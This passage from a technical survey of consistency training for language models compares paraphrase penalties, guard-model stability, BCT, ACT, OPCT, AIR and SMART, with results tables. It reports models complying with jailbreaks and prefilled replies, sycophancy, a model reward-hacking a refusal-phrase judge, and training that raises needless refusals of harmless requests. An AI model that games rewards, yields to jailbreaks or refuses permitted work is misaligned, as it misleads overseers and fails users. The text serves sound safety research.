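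The estimate of the divergence is correct on average, but its gradient is not, because changing the weights during training also changes which replies the model samples. Treating the distribution that the reply was sampled from as a fixed target avoids this error, as in fine-tuning on self-generated answers.

Many implementations divide the sum of the per-token divergences by the length of the reply. This stops long replies from dominating the penalty, but it also reduces the weight of a decisive token. If the first of 100 tokens determines whether the model refuses, and the prompts give different next-token distributions only there, the average is a hundredth of the divergence at that token.

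### What it costs

Writing and filtering the paraphrases takes k generations and k checks per training prompt, but the trainer can do this once and reuse the results. The remaining computation recurs throughout training. The table shows this computation for one prompt, including the pass already required for the task loss.

| What the penalty compares | Replies to generate | Passes through the model (k = 4) |
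|---|---|---|
| Nothing (task loss only) | 0 | 1 |
| Probabilities along the known answer | 0 | k + 1 = 5 |
| Probabilities along one reply sampled from the original prompt | 1 | k + 2 = 6 |
| Probabilities along a reply from each wording, for every pair of wordings | k + 1 = 5 | (k + 1)² + 1 = 26 |

A pass processes a prompt and a whole reply at once. Generating a reply is much slower because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 200-token reply takes 200 sequential steps. The trainer also has to keep generating new replies, since old ones no longer follow the model's current distribution.

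The option that uses the known answer needs no more passes than data augmentation, which adds the k paraphrases to the training data with the right answer attached. Data augmentation is simpler and also teaches a model to answer different wordings alike, so it is the baseline a penalty has to beat.

### The penalty against extra data

The applications below all set the distance between paraphrases to zero. They test the invariance term, but not a limit on pairs with different meanings.

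In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) added a Jensen–Shannon penalty when training LLaMA-7b, an early open model from Meta, to interpret voice-assistant commands. The model had to name the user's intent, such as setting an alarm, and label the words that gave details, such as the time. The researchers altered the commands by replacing words with synonyms or similar-sounding words, or by paraphrasing the whole command. Their loss combined the penalty with separate terms for errors on the original and altered commands.

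Synonyms and sound-alikes left the number of words unchanged, so the penalty compared the two output distributions token by token. Paraphrases changed the length, so for these the penalty compared the average distributions over the whole reply. Averaging ignores the order of the tokens. If one prompt leads to "yes" followed by "no" and the other to "no" followed by "yes", both averages are half yes and half no, and the penalty is zero.

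Paraphrasing the commands reduced the model's accuracy on intents by 8.6%. The penalty recovered 9% of that loss when training included no term for errors on the altered commands. Training on about 6,000 paraphrases without the penalty recovered 31%, and adding the penalty raised this to 57%, the same as training on about 50,000 paraphrases without it. For labelling details, recovery was 6% with the penalty but no error term on altered commands, 45% with the smaller set of paraphrases, 60% with that set and the penalty, and 74% with the larger set. The penalty seems to supplement correct answers and does little without them on the altered wording. This makes sense, since it pushes two outputs to match without indicating which is correct. How much it adds also varies a good deal. It raised recovery on details from 47% to 85% with synonyms, but recovery on intents only from 46% to 47% with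 sound-alikes.

The *reWordBench* experiments on reward models compare data augmentation with the penalty more cleanly, because both methods used the same paraphrases. Here r(y) is the model's score for a reply, s is the score that people gave it, and ỹ is a paraphrase of the reply written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Data augmentation minimises (r(y) − s)² + (r(ỹ) − s)², while the penalised version minimises (r(y) − s)² + 10 × (r(y) − r(ỹ))². The test was to pick the better of two replies, before and after 28 kinds of change that should not affect the choice.

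| Category | Accuracy lost, standard training | Accuracy lost, data augmentation | Accuracy lost, penalty | Accuracy on unaltered text, standard and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 points | 12.2 | 7.9 | 93.6% and 90.5% |
| Hard chat | 16.6 points | 12.9 | 8.7 | 70.6% and 66.4% |
| Safety | 9.2 points | 7.2 | 5.8 | 84.6% and 78.9% |
| Reasoning | 20.7 points | 18.2 | 15.8 | 86.6% and 84.9% |

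The penalty reduced the loss of accuracy in every category, but partly because the penalised model was less accurate to begin with. On the altered text, it was 3 to 4 points more accurate than the model with standard training in three categories and 2 points less accurate in safety. The safety result may be due to the training data, which consisted of open-ended conversations without explicit safety examples.

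The penalised reward model was also more useful for choosing replies. When each reward model picked the best of 64 candidates, or its picks were used as training data, a judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the training paraphrases.

### Verdicts without labels

A consistency target doesn't need correct answers, which is useful when labels are expensive. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried this on guard models, which score a reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). In one example, a guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

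They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, and counted a flip whenever at least one paraphrase moved a reply's score across 0.5. Among replies that a guard had scored as unsafe (0.25 or below), between 36% and 75% flipped, depending on the model. Among those it had scored as safe (0.75 or above), fewer than 1% did. The unsafe group was probably small, since some of the percentages are as round as 50.00% and 75.00%. The imbalance is worrying because a flip from unsafe to safe lets harmful text through.

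To fix this, Pinneri and Louizos chose a target score for each set of paraphrases and trained the guard to lower the average distance between its scores and that target. Using the mean as the target made verdicts very stable by pushing scores upwards, until some guards no longer placed any replies in the confidently unsafe group. Accuracy fell on a set of replies with human safety labels. Any penalty on differences risks making a model give constant answers, and this training had moved the guards in that direction.

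The proposed remedy is a target that depends on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. For scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, where higher is safer, the target is 0.12, which is more cautious than the mean of 0.37. But when most paraphrases look safe and a few look unsafe, the rule trains the guard to score them all as safe, even if the few unsafe scores were correct.

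With this target, average flip rates fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. These averages give equal weight to the unsafe, ambiguous and safe groups. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the guards and fell by 0.1 points for the other. Both ShieldGemma models became more consistent but were still less than 50% accurate.

### A rival that changes the updates

Sadrieh's results are less favourable to the penalty. He trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, using several human-written templates for each dataset. Every method used the same training questions. One method shuffled all the templates together as ordinary data. Another put all the wordings of a question into the same training batch, and a third did this and added the Jensen–Shannon penalty of Qiang and colleagues.

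Sadrieh's own proposal, Prompt-TIES, changes how gradients from different wordings are combined instead of adding a penalty. Each wording of a question produces a gradient, whose entries give the direction and amount each weight should change to lower the loss on that wording. Ordinary training averages these gradients, but Sadrieh found that at least two wordings gave entries with opposite signs for 57% of the weights in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompt-TIES sets the smallest 20% of entries in each gradient to zero. For each weight, it then totals the positive and negative entries separately and averages only those with the sign of the larger total. If three wordings give entries of +3, +2 and −4 for a weight, the plain average is 0.33, while Prompt-TIES gives 2.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops entries at random instead of dropping the smallest.

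The table shows the variance of a single question's score across wordings. It includes only questions that the model could solve in at least one wording. A lower variance means steadier scores.

| Model | Shuffled wordings | Wordings grouped in a batch | Grouped, with penalty | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
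| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

The penalty clearly helped on one of the four models. On the smallest, it made answers less steady and lowered the average score from 54.7 to 51.1 out of 100. Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variation on the two small models but had no consistent advantage on the large ones, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. He advises caution about Qwen3-8B in particular, because his set-up left its output layer untrained.

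These scores measured how closely the generated text matched the reference answer. When Sadrieh instead scored each model by which listed option it gave the highest probability, the advantage of Prompt-TIES over shuffled wordings nearly vanished on the small models, with variances of 0.151 against 0.165 and 0.063 against 0.064. He argues that this scoring method hides real sensitivity, but the result could also mean that Prompt-TIES mostly makes the form of the answer more consistent.

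The comparison is not conclusive evidence against the penalty, because Sadrieh used a weak version of it. He computed it only on the known answer, not on sampled replies. He also averaged the distributions over the answer's tokens before comparing them, although he could have compared them token by token because his wordings shared the same answer. He tuned the penalty's weight on only one model, choosing among four values.

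### Faulty paraphrases

The estimate depends on the paraphrases having the same meaning, and automatic filters let mistakes through. Qiang and colleagues kept an altered command if its embedding similarity to the original was above 0.85. Their filter accepted "set a reminder for today at ten am" as a paraphrase of "Create an alarm for today at ten am". The original model treated the reminder as a calendar entry, and the trained model treated it as an alarm. Qiang and colleagues present this change as a repaired error, but the dataset has separate labels for alarms and calendar entries, and a user who asked for a reminder might well be annoyed to get an alarm.

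Pinneri and Louizos give a similar example, in which "Prevent any unauthorized access" counts as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in". They used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to judge them. They measured the judge's accuracy on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted, people had rated only 64% as very similar or better. Requiring the judge to be at least 98% confident raised this to 92%, but it then missed more than 90% of the genuine matches.

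The 64% probably makes the filter look worse than it was in use, because only a quarter of the test pairs were genuine matches, whereas most attempts at a paraphrase succeed. The judge accepted 57% of the genuine matches and about 10% of the other pairs. If 90% of generated paraphrases were sound and the judge accepted the same proportions, about 98% of those it accepted would be sound. However, a failed paraphrase usually differs from the original only in a detail, which makes it harder to judge than a pair of unrelated sentences.

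Even a small share of faulty pairs can account for most of the penalty. Suppose that 5% of pairs are faulty and their outputs differ by 0.85 in TV, while the outputs for sound pairs differ by 0.05 on average. The faulty pairs then contribute 47% of the penalty. If training reduces the difference for sound pairs to 0.01 before it has much effect on the faulty pairs, the faulty pairs' share rises to 82%, so further training acts increasingly on them.

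A strict filter can instead make the estimate too low, because it tends to keep paraphrases that closely resemble the original, which the model may already treat alike. Training then never reaches the unusual wordings. Human-written templates avoid some of these problems, but Sadrieh still had to check them by hand and removed some that no reader could have answered as intended. One read "What is this question asking for?" about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and the expected answer was "other location".

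### Carrying over to other changes

Users will reword things in ways that the generator did not, so a penalty is much more useful if it also reduces sensitivity to changes not used in training, as it did for the *reWordBench* reward models. Alterations other than paraphrase, such as typos and stray quotation marks, lowered the penalised model's score by 8.3 points in chat, compared with 15.9 for standard training, and by 16.6 points in reasoning, compared with 21.9. Oddly, the effect on paraphrase was less consistent. With the penalty, the drop shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points in chat but grew from 4.9 to 5.5 in reasoning. Part of the reason may be that training paraphrased only the replies, while the test paraphrased the prompts as well.

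Pinneri and Louizos tested their guards on replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, flips became rarer among confidently unsafe replies for all six guards. The smaller Llama Guard's rate, for example, fell from 85% to 27%. But flips became more common among confidently safe replies for three of the six, including the larger Granite Guardian, whose rate rose from 19% to 27%. Training also changes which replies fall into each group, so the figures before and after do not cover exactly the same replies.

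Sadrieh set a harder test by using both new wordings and new tasks. On new questions from the training tasks, the penalty lowered the divergence at the first token of the reply from 0.025 to 0.021 for the larger Llama model, compared with grouping the wordings without a penalty. On the new tasks, the divergence was slightly higher with the penalty, at 0.062 compared with 0.058. The reward models and guards had the same task throughout, scoring replies, so an effect may carry over more easily to new wordings than to new tasks. Sadrieh also found that, across training methods, lower divergence went with steadier scores on the training tasks, with rank correlations of about 0.7 averaged over the four models, but on the new tasks the correlations were close to zero.

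## Training the model to match its own answers

A penalty on the difference between two outputs usually pushes each towards the other, even when the trainer knows that one is better. Suppose a model answers a question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user favours it. The trainer wants to change only the second answer, so consistency training treats the first as a fixed target, using what researchers call a stop-gradient.

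Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, is the simplest version. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on two problems. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated view regardless of whether it is correct. A jailbreak is a wording designed to make a model grant a request that it would normally refuse. The procedure is:

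1. Have the model answer a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Add a misleading cue to make a wrapped prompt. For sycophancy, the cue is a remark that the user favours a particular wrong option.
3. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, to give its answer from step 1 in reply to the wrapped prompt.

The model generates all its answers before fine-tuning begins, and each one then requires a single pass, like any other training example. BCT therefore avoids the repeated generation that makes a penalty on sampled replies compute-intensive, and it does not need labelled correct answers.

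### The loss as a KL divergence

Let p₀ be the model with its initial weights and p the model during fine-tuning, with x as the clean prompt and x′ as the wrapped one. For an answer y, the loss is −log p(y|x′). Averaging over answers sampled from p₀(·|x) gives:

average loss = −Σ p₀(y|x) log p(y|x′) = KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)) + H

Here H = −Σ p₀(y|x) log p₀(y|x) is the entropy of the clean distribution. It depends only on the initial weights, so fine-tuning cannot change it, and lowering the average loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. BCT is therefore a smoothness penalty in which the output distance is KL, the distance between the prompts is zero, and training can change only the distribution for the wrapped prompt.

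In the Canberra example, the model gives probabilities of 0.90 for yes and 0.10 for no. If the user adds that they doubt it and the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.60, the average loss is 0.876, of which 0.551 is KL and 0.325 is H. If fine-tuning restores the original probabilities exactly, the loss is still 0.325.

The equation holds only if the trainer samples the answers. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the target in this example is "yes" every time, and the loss is lowest when "yes" has probability 1. BCT would then make the model more confident with the misleading cue than it was without it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used the model's most likely answers as their BCT targets for sycophancy in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*.

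The loss also doesn't stop the answers to clean prompts from changing. Both prompts use the same weights, so fine-tuning on one can shift the answers to the other. The trained model may then match its old answers to clean prompts but not its new ones. Han and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-8B. They define the effect of a cue as the rate at which the model picks the suggested wrong option with the cue, minus the rate without it. BCT reduced this effect from 10.3 to 6.6 points, but the share of questions with the same answer to both prompts rose only from 84.3% to 84.6%.

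### Choosing what to ignore

The cue in a wrapped prompt adds information, so the prompt is not strictly a paraphrase. The designer decides that this information should make no difference and sets the distance to zero. Some of Han and colleagues' test prompts attribute the wrong answer to a leading expert, although outside a test an expert's opinion is often a good reason to change one's mind.

In both sets of sycophancy experiments, the suggested option is always wrong, so a model that had learned to disregard everything users say about a question would do just as well as one that had learned to weigh their opinions sensibly. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might ignore too much and that their tests were not exhaustive.

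The designer also has to check that the clean answers are good, because BCT trains the model to repeat bad answers as readily as good ones. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs where the model refused the plain harmful request but complied with the wrapped version. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal vectors, or activations, instead of its answers. A transformer has a vector for each token, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. In a preliminary experiment, they ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on a wrapped prompt and overwrote its residual stream with the one from the clean prompt. The share of questions on which the model resisted the wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Overwriting a single layer raised it only to 65%.

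Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce the clean vectors without this intervention. Its loss is:

average over layers and shared positions of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h is the current model's vector, and h₀, the fixed target, is the initial model's vector for the same token in the clean prompt. The average includes only the run of tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position was unstable. If the cue comes near the end of the prompt, few tokens are left to compare.

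The probabilities for the first token of a reply depend only on the final layer's vector at the last position of the prompt. An ACT loss of zero would therefore make those probabilities the same as for the clean prompt. The rest of the reply could still differ, because later tokens can attend to the cue's vectors.

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on five Google models. To test sycophancy, they inserted wrong suggestions into questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam set. To test unsafe compliance, they wrapped harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset. They also measured needless refusals, using requests from the WildJailbreak dataset that look harmful but aren't. Each cell below gives the percentage before training, after BCT and after ACT.

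| Model | Resisted the wrong suggestion | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9, 61.7, 64.0 | 54.4, 2.1, 16.9 | 95.2, 92.2, 93.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4, 80.0, 82.4 | 71.3, 3.5, 13.5 | 93.3, 90.5, 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1, 74.0, 73.3 | 88.8, 33.7, 72.4 | 98.1, 92.4, 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8, 79.5, 80.1 | 76.4, 11.0, 56.3 | 97.1, 89.4, 100.0 |
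| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0, 89.2, 86.7 | 67.8, 2.9, 52.2 | 98.1, 73.1, 95.2 |

The two methods do about equally well on sycophancy, and neither changed accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by more than 2.5 points. BCT is far more effective on harmful requests, but it also raised the share of the harmless requests that Gemini refused from 2% to 27%. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests, the share that Gemini answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%.

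Some of the increase in needless refusals may be avoidable. Irpan and colleagues chose the final version of each model by a score that balanced safety and helpfulness, and other BCT settings produced fewer needless refusals but were somewhat less safe. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix into safety training. The estimates are rough, because the two sets of harmless prompts contain only 105 and 86 prompts. Irpan and colleagues describe ACT as having virtually no effect on needless refusals, but Gemini's answer rate on XSTest fell to 81.4% after ACT, and with so few prompts the drop could be chance or a real effect.

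Using the model's own answers as targets also keeps the targets up to date as the model improves. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on sycophancy targets from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. But the targets can come from another model. In the jailbreak experiment, they used replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, and the trained model answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 73.1% after BCT. It also complied with 11.2% of harmful requests, compared with 2.9% after BCT.

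They also tried a method that trains the model towards its reply to the clean prompt and away from its old reply to the wrapped one. This worked very well against sycophancy in the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

### Outputs or activations

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies consistency training to each part. The MLP version penalises 1 minus the cosine between the vectors inside the MLP for the clean and wrapped prompts. The attention version penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two prompts' attention weights, because each token's weights add up to 1 and so form a distribution. In both versions, the values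 for the clean prompt come from the initial model and stay fixed.

They compared these with BCT and ACT on five open models. The sycophancy columns below give the share of the cue's original effect that remained after training, and the last column gives compliance with ClearHarm requests.

| Method | Cue effect remaining, held-out prompts | Cue effect remaining, MMLU | Complied with harmful requests |
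|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| BCT | 78% | 95% | 36% |
| ACT | 4% | 3% | Unclear |
| MLP | 19% | 10% | 37% |
| Attention | 2% | 9% | 27% |

The ACT entry is unclear because the paper's summary reports 36% for both ACT and BCT, but its detailed results list ACT as untested on harmful requests.

Gautam and colleagues' results for BCT contradict those of Irpan and colleagues. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT worked slightly better than ACT against sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues found that, in the same model, BCT left the cue's effect on MMLU unchanged at 52 points, while ACT reduced it to almost zero. They also found no benefit from BCT on ClearHarm, where Irpan and colleagues had found that it sharply reduced compliance.

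The most likely explanation is that Gautam and colleagues trained too little for BCT to take effect. They made one pass over 4,000 sycophancy prompts and trained only a small set of added weights, whereas Irpan and colleagues updated the attention weights directly and searched for the best learning rate for each method. Han and colleagues also trained only added weights, but they used more than three times as many prompts for most models and found that BCT reduced the effect of a cue by 36% to 50%. The comparison by Gautam and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that activation targets work with little training than it is evidence that BCT doesn't work.

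The activation methods also had less effect on another sycophancy test, a set of questions from Anthropic on which a model that ignored the user's views would score 50%. The average score was 90% before training and between 80% and 84% afterwards. BCT's average was 78%, mainly because of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 92% to 46%. After training to match attention, Qwen3-4B complied with 27% of the ClearHarm requests, up from 6%.

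Activation matching cannot work against an attacker who has enough control over the software to write the opening words of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. In these models, each token draws only on earlier tokens, so the forced opening does not change the activations for the prompt before it. The clean and wrapped activations over the prompt are therefore identical, and the loss is zero before training starts. BCT can still train on the outputs, which differ after the forced opening. It reduced the extra compliance from such openings from 44 points to zero. The MLP version matched this result only after Gautam and colleagues added BCT to it.

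Activation matching also failed when the unwanted behaviour developed over a long conversation. After a user has rejected its answers many times, Gemma 3 27B starts producing replies that resemble distress. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, while all three activation methods made them more common.

What a model learns from one kind of cue can be wrong for another. Training Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after rejection raised its compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%, possibly because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. Training it with BCT on jailbreaks reduced the effect of sycophantic cues by 58% but left compliance with harmful requests at 51%, which suggests that it had not learned a general resistance to misleading context.

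The training can also generalise more broadly than the designer intended. Biographical facts about a notorious figure can lead a model to speak as that person, even when each fact is individually innocuous. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train a Gemma model to ignore such facts about Hitler, and it then stopped adopting any of 44 personas, including Einstein and Shakespeare. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same result. The model's answers to questions about values stayed good, but the change would be a loss for someone who wants a model for role-play. The MLP version also suppressed every persona, and it lowered the average score for answers about values with the harmless personas from 90 to 60 out of 100.

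Both papers found that matching outputs changes the model differently from matching activations. Irpan and colleagues found that the clean and wrapped activations moved further apart during BCT, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT and their two new methods reduced one another's losses and shifted the activations in similar directions, whereas BCT shifted them in an unrelated direction. Combining BCT and ACT didn't help when Irpan and colleagues tried it on Gemini, even though the two methods change the model differently. Average compliance with harmful requests was 6.6% with both and 5.7% with BCT alone, and needless refusals were about the same.

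Gautam and colleagues report almost no loss of general ability from any method on tests of arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. For both Gemma models, the average score after all eight training runs is identical to the original to three decimal places. Such an exact match is surprising for models whose behaviour had changed so much, so the result needs checking.

### Scoring the model's current replies

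BCT fine-tunes the model on fixed answers generated from the clean prompt. Like the penalties on known answers that Sadrieh criticised, it never trains on the replies the model itself would write to the wrapped prompt. Han and colleagues propose on-policy consistency training (OPCT), which instead trains on what the model currently writes.

At each step, the model samples a reply to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the initial model then reads the same reply after the clean prompt, and the trainer compares the two probabilities of each token:

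δₜ = log p(yₜ | x′, y₍<t₎) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

A large positive δ means that the current model gave the token a much higher probability than the frozen copy did, so training lowers that probability. By the chain rule, the sum of δ over a reply's tokens, averaged over sampled replies, is KL(p(·|x′) ‖ p₀(·|x)), which is the reverse of the divergence in BCT.

As with the sampled penalty, the direction matters for rare but dangerous replies. Suppose the frozen model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99, and the current model refuses the wrapped version with probability 0.50. Only one in a hundred BCT targets would comply, and BCT would train the model to reproduce it. With OPCT, half the sampled replies comply, and each has a δ of log(0.50/0.01), or 3.9.

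The frozen copy's predictions depend on the reply's opening words as well as the prompt. If those words wrongly grant the request, the copy may well assign high probability to further compliance, so most of the correction probably falls on the first few tokens.

Han and colleagues tested OPCT for sycophancy on three open models, using 6,000 pairs of MMLU prompts. On average, the models chose the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Some of those choices were mistakes the models would have made without the suggestion. For Nemotron-30B, a model from Nvidia, the effect of the suggestion itself fell further, from 13.3 percentage points to 6.6 with BCT and 3.5 with OPCT.

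For jailbreaks, they trained each model on 100 harmful requests and tested it on others. On a fixed set of wrapped requests, BCT and OPCT both reduced compliance from about a third to between 0% and 4%. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave the attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. The table gives the percentages before training, after BCT and after OPCT.

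| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Hard science questions | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95, 17, 0 | 41, 39, 43 | 89, 88, 89 | 84, 45, 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100, 12, 1 | 57, 17, 38 | 81, 57, 59 | 84, 77, 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94, 0, 0 | 63, 4, 58 | 91, 7, 88 | 74, 10, 62 |

(The paper's abstract and main text give several conflicting figures for BCT against this attacker, so these come from its detailed results.)

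The two Qwen models clearly resisted the attacker better with OPCT. The title's claim of minimal capability degradation is less well supported. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics after OPCT, and every model became worse at following instructions. These losses look small mainly in comparison with those from BCT. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b was unable to do most of the tasks, so it was safe only because it had lost the ability to be useful.

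The training settings may have made BCT look worse than it is. In the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues gave it a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's and trained gpt-oss-20b on the same hundred requests nine times. Irpan and colleagues found that, after jailbreak training with BCT, Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9% on MMLU and Gemma 3 27B scored 82.7%, no lower than the untrained models scored in their sycophancy experiments. Gemini's score was lower, at 85.4% compared with 90.3%. Offline training can therefore do much less damage than it did to gpt-oss-20b. But the settings probably don't explain the whole difference, because BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three ability tests by between 15 and 35 points after sycophancy training, where the learning rates were closer, while OPCT lowered them by about 7 at most.

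Han and colleagues also reversed the roles of the two prompts. The frozen copy received a safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for very young children, and the model in training received only a question to which the fact was relevant. They wanted the model to mention the danger without a reminder. OPCT did better than fine-tuning on prepared answers for two of the three models and equalled it for the third. On a matching set of harmless questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after OPCT, which Han and colleagues attribute to needless refusals on a few topics. The other two models stayed at or above their original scores.

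OPCT takes much longer to run than BCT because the model has to keep writing new replies. For sycophancy, training three models with OPCT took about 48 hours, while six BCT runs took about two and a half hours, including the time to generate the answers.

### Choosing the more trustworthy prompt

All these methods assume that the clean prompt gets the better answer. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead choose which answer to hold fixed by how reliably the trainer can mark it. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write replies that score well. A simple rule can mark a multiple-choice answer, but an open-ended reply usually needs another model as judge, and the model in training can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

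Anchor invariance regularisation (AIR) puts both kinds of prompt about the same underlying request into one group. It calls the ones that a rule can mark anchors, and for every other prompt it adds this penalty:

(average reward on the open prompt − fixed average reward on the anchors)²

The penalty has to treat the anchor reward as fixed, because a symmetric penalty also pushes the model to do worse on the anchors, the prompts where its score is most reliable. Suppose the average reward is 0.9 on the anchors and 0.5 on an open prompt. A symmetric penalty falls by the same amount whether the open reward rises to 0.6 or the anchor reward drops to 0.8. Fixing the anchor reward removes the incentive to lower it, although changes to the shared weights can still affect the anchors indirectly.

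The penalty works in both directions. If an open prompt earns a higher reward than the anchors, AIR lowers the reward on the assumption that the model is exploiting the judge. This assumption is reasonable when the judge is weak, but the method also penalises a model that has actually done better on the open version.

AIR is looser than the other requirements because it compares only average rewards. Two output distributions can have the same average reward, or the same average accuracy, and still be far apart.

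Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. They gave the model credit for a group of prompts only if it handled every version correctly, much as Thakur and colleagues did for rewordings. The table shows results for one of Wang and colleagues' two reinforcement learning methods, where a different model and procedure generated the new types of prompt.

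| Test | No penalty | Symmetric penalty | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar types of prompt | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
| Safety, new types of prompt | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral dilemmas, new types of prompt | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Mathematics, familiar types of prompt | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematics, new types of prompt | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

The symmetric penalty did the most harm on safety and moral questions, where the open prompts depend on a judge, and little harm on mathematics, where rules can mark most answers. This fits the explanation that the penalty was worsening the reliable side. AIR's benefit in mathematics is less certain. With the other reinforcement learning method, it scored 51.3% on new types of mathematics prompt, compared with 54.9% without a penalty.

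In a harsher test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that gave full reward to any open-ended reply containing a stock refusal phrase. A stricter judge confirmed that the model trained without AIR learned to earn this reward without behaving safely. The model trained with AIR also earned the reward but behaved much better, because it still had to answer the anchors correctly.

The penalty weight needs careful tuning because setting it too high reduced overall accuracy. The safety prompts all derive from harmful requests, so these scores don't measure whether AIR makes a model refuse harmless requests more often, which was BCT's main drawback on Gemini.

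## Replacing text changes with small changes to embeddings

Training on rewordings requires a supply of them, and nobody can calculate which one will change a model's output most. Text is discrete, so a trainer can't alter a word like "cheap" slightly and follow a gradient to a wording that changes the output more. The trainer must test candidates one at a time. Embeddings are vectors, so software can move them by any amount and compute which movement changes the output fastest, much as Bungert and colleagues did with pixels.

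Trainers use this freedom in two ways. They can search a small region around a prompt's embeddings for the point where the output differs most and penalise that difference, or they can penalise the derivatives of the output with respect to the embeddings at the prompt itself. Neither approach needs paraphrases. Both assume that a model whose output changes little when its embeddings move slightly will also be less sensitive to changes of wording, and the evidence for this is mixed.

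### Searching for the worst nearby point

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used the search when fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa, language models of that period that classify text instead of writing it. They added λ times this penalty to the task loss:

R = average over examples of [ max D(f(x̃), f(x)) over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r ]

Here x is the list of embeddings for an example's tokens, x̃ is an altered copy, and f gives the output distribution. D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The region around x, which researchers call a ball of radius r, is a cube here because ‖x̃ − x‖ is the largest change to any single coordinate. The radius r is 0.00001. Jiang and colleagues credit the penalty to earlier work in other fields and say they were the first to use it for fine-tuning language models.

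One update has four steps:

1. Add a little random noise to the embeddings of each example. Without it the search could not start, because D is at its minimum when x̃ equals x and its gradient there is zero.
2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to x̃ and scale it so that its largest entry is 1.
3. Move x̃ by 0.001 times this gradient, then pull back to the edge of the cube any coordinate that has left it.
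4. Hold x̃ fixed and adjust the model's weights to lower the task loss plus λR.

The first three steps are the inner maximisation and the last is the outer minimisation. Jiang and colleagues took only one search step per update. That step is a hundred times the radius, so nearly every coordinate whose gradient is more than a few per cent of the largest ends up at the edge of the cube.

SMART has a second penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of a running average of its earlier versions. Jiang and colleagues tested the two penalties together on GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks. The table shows BERT's accuracy on two of the tasks. In both, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

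| Training | MNLI (393,000 examples) | RTE (2,500 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| SMART without the second penalty | 85.4% | 71.2% |

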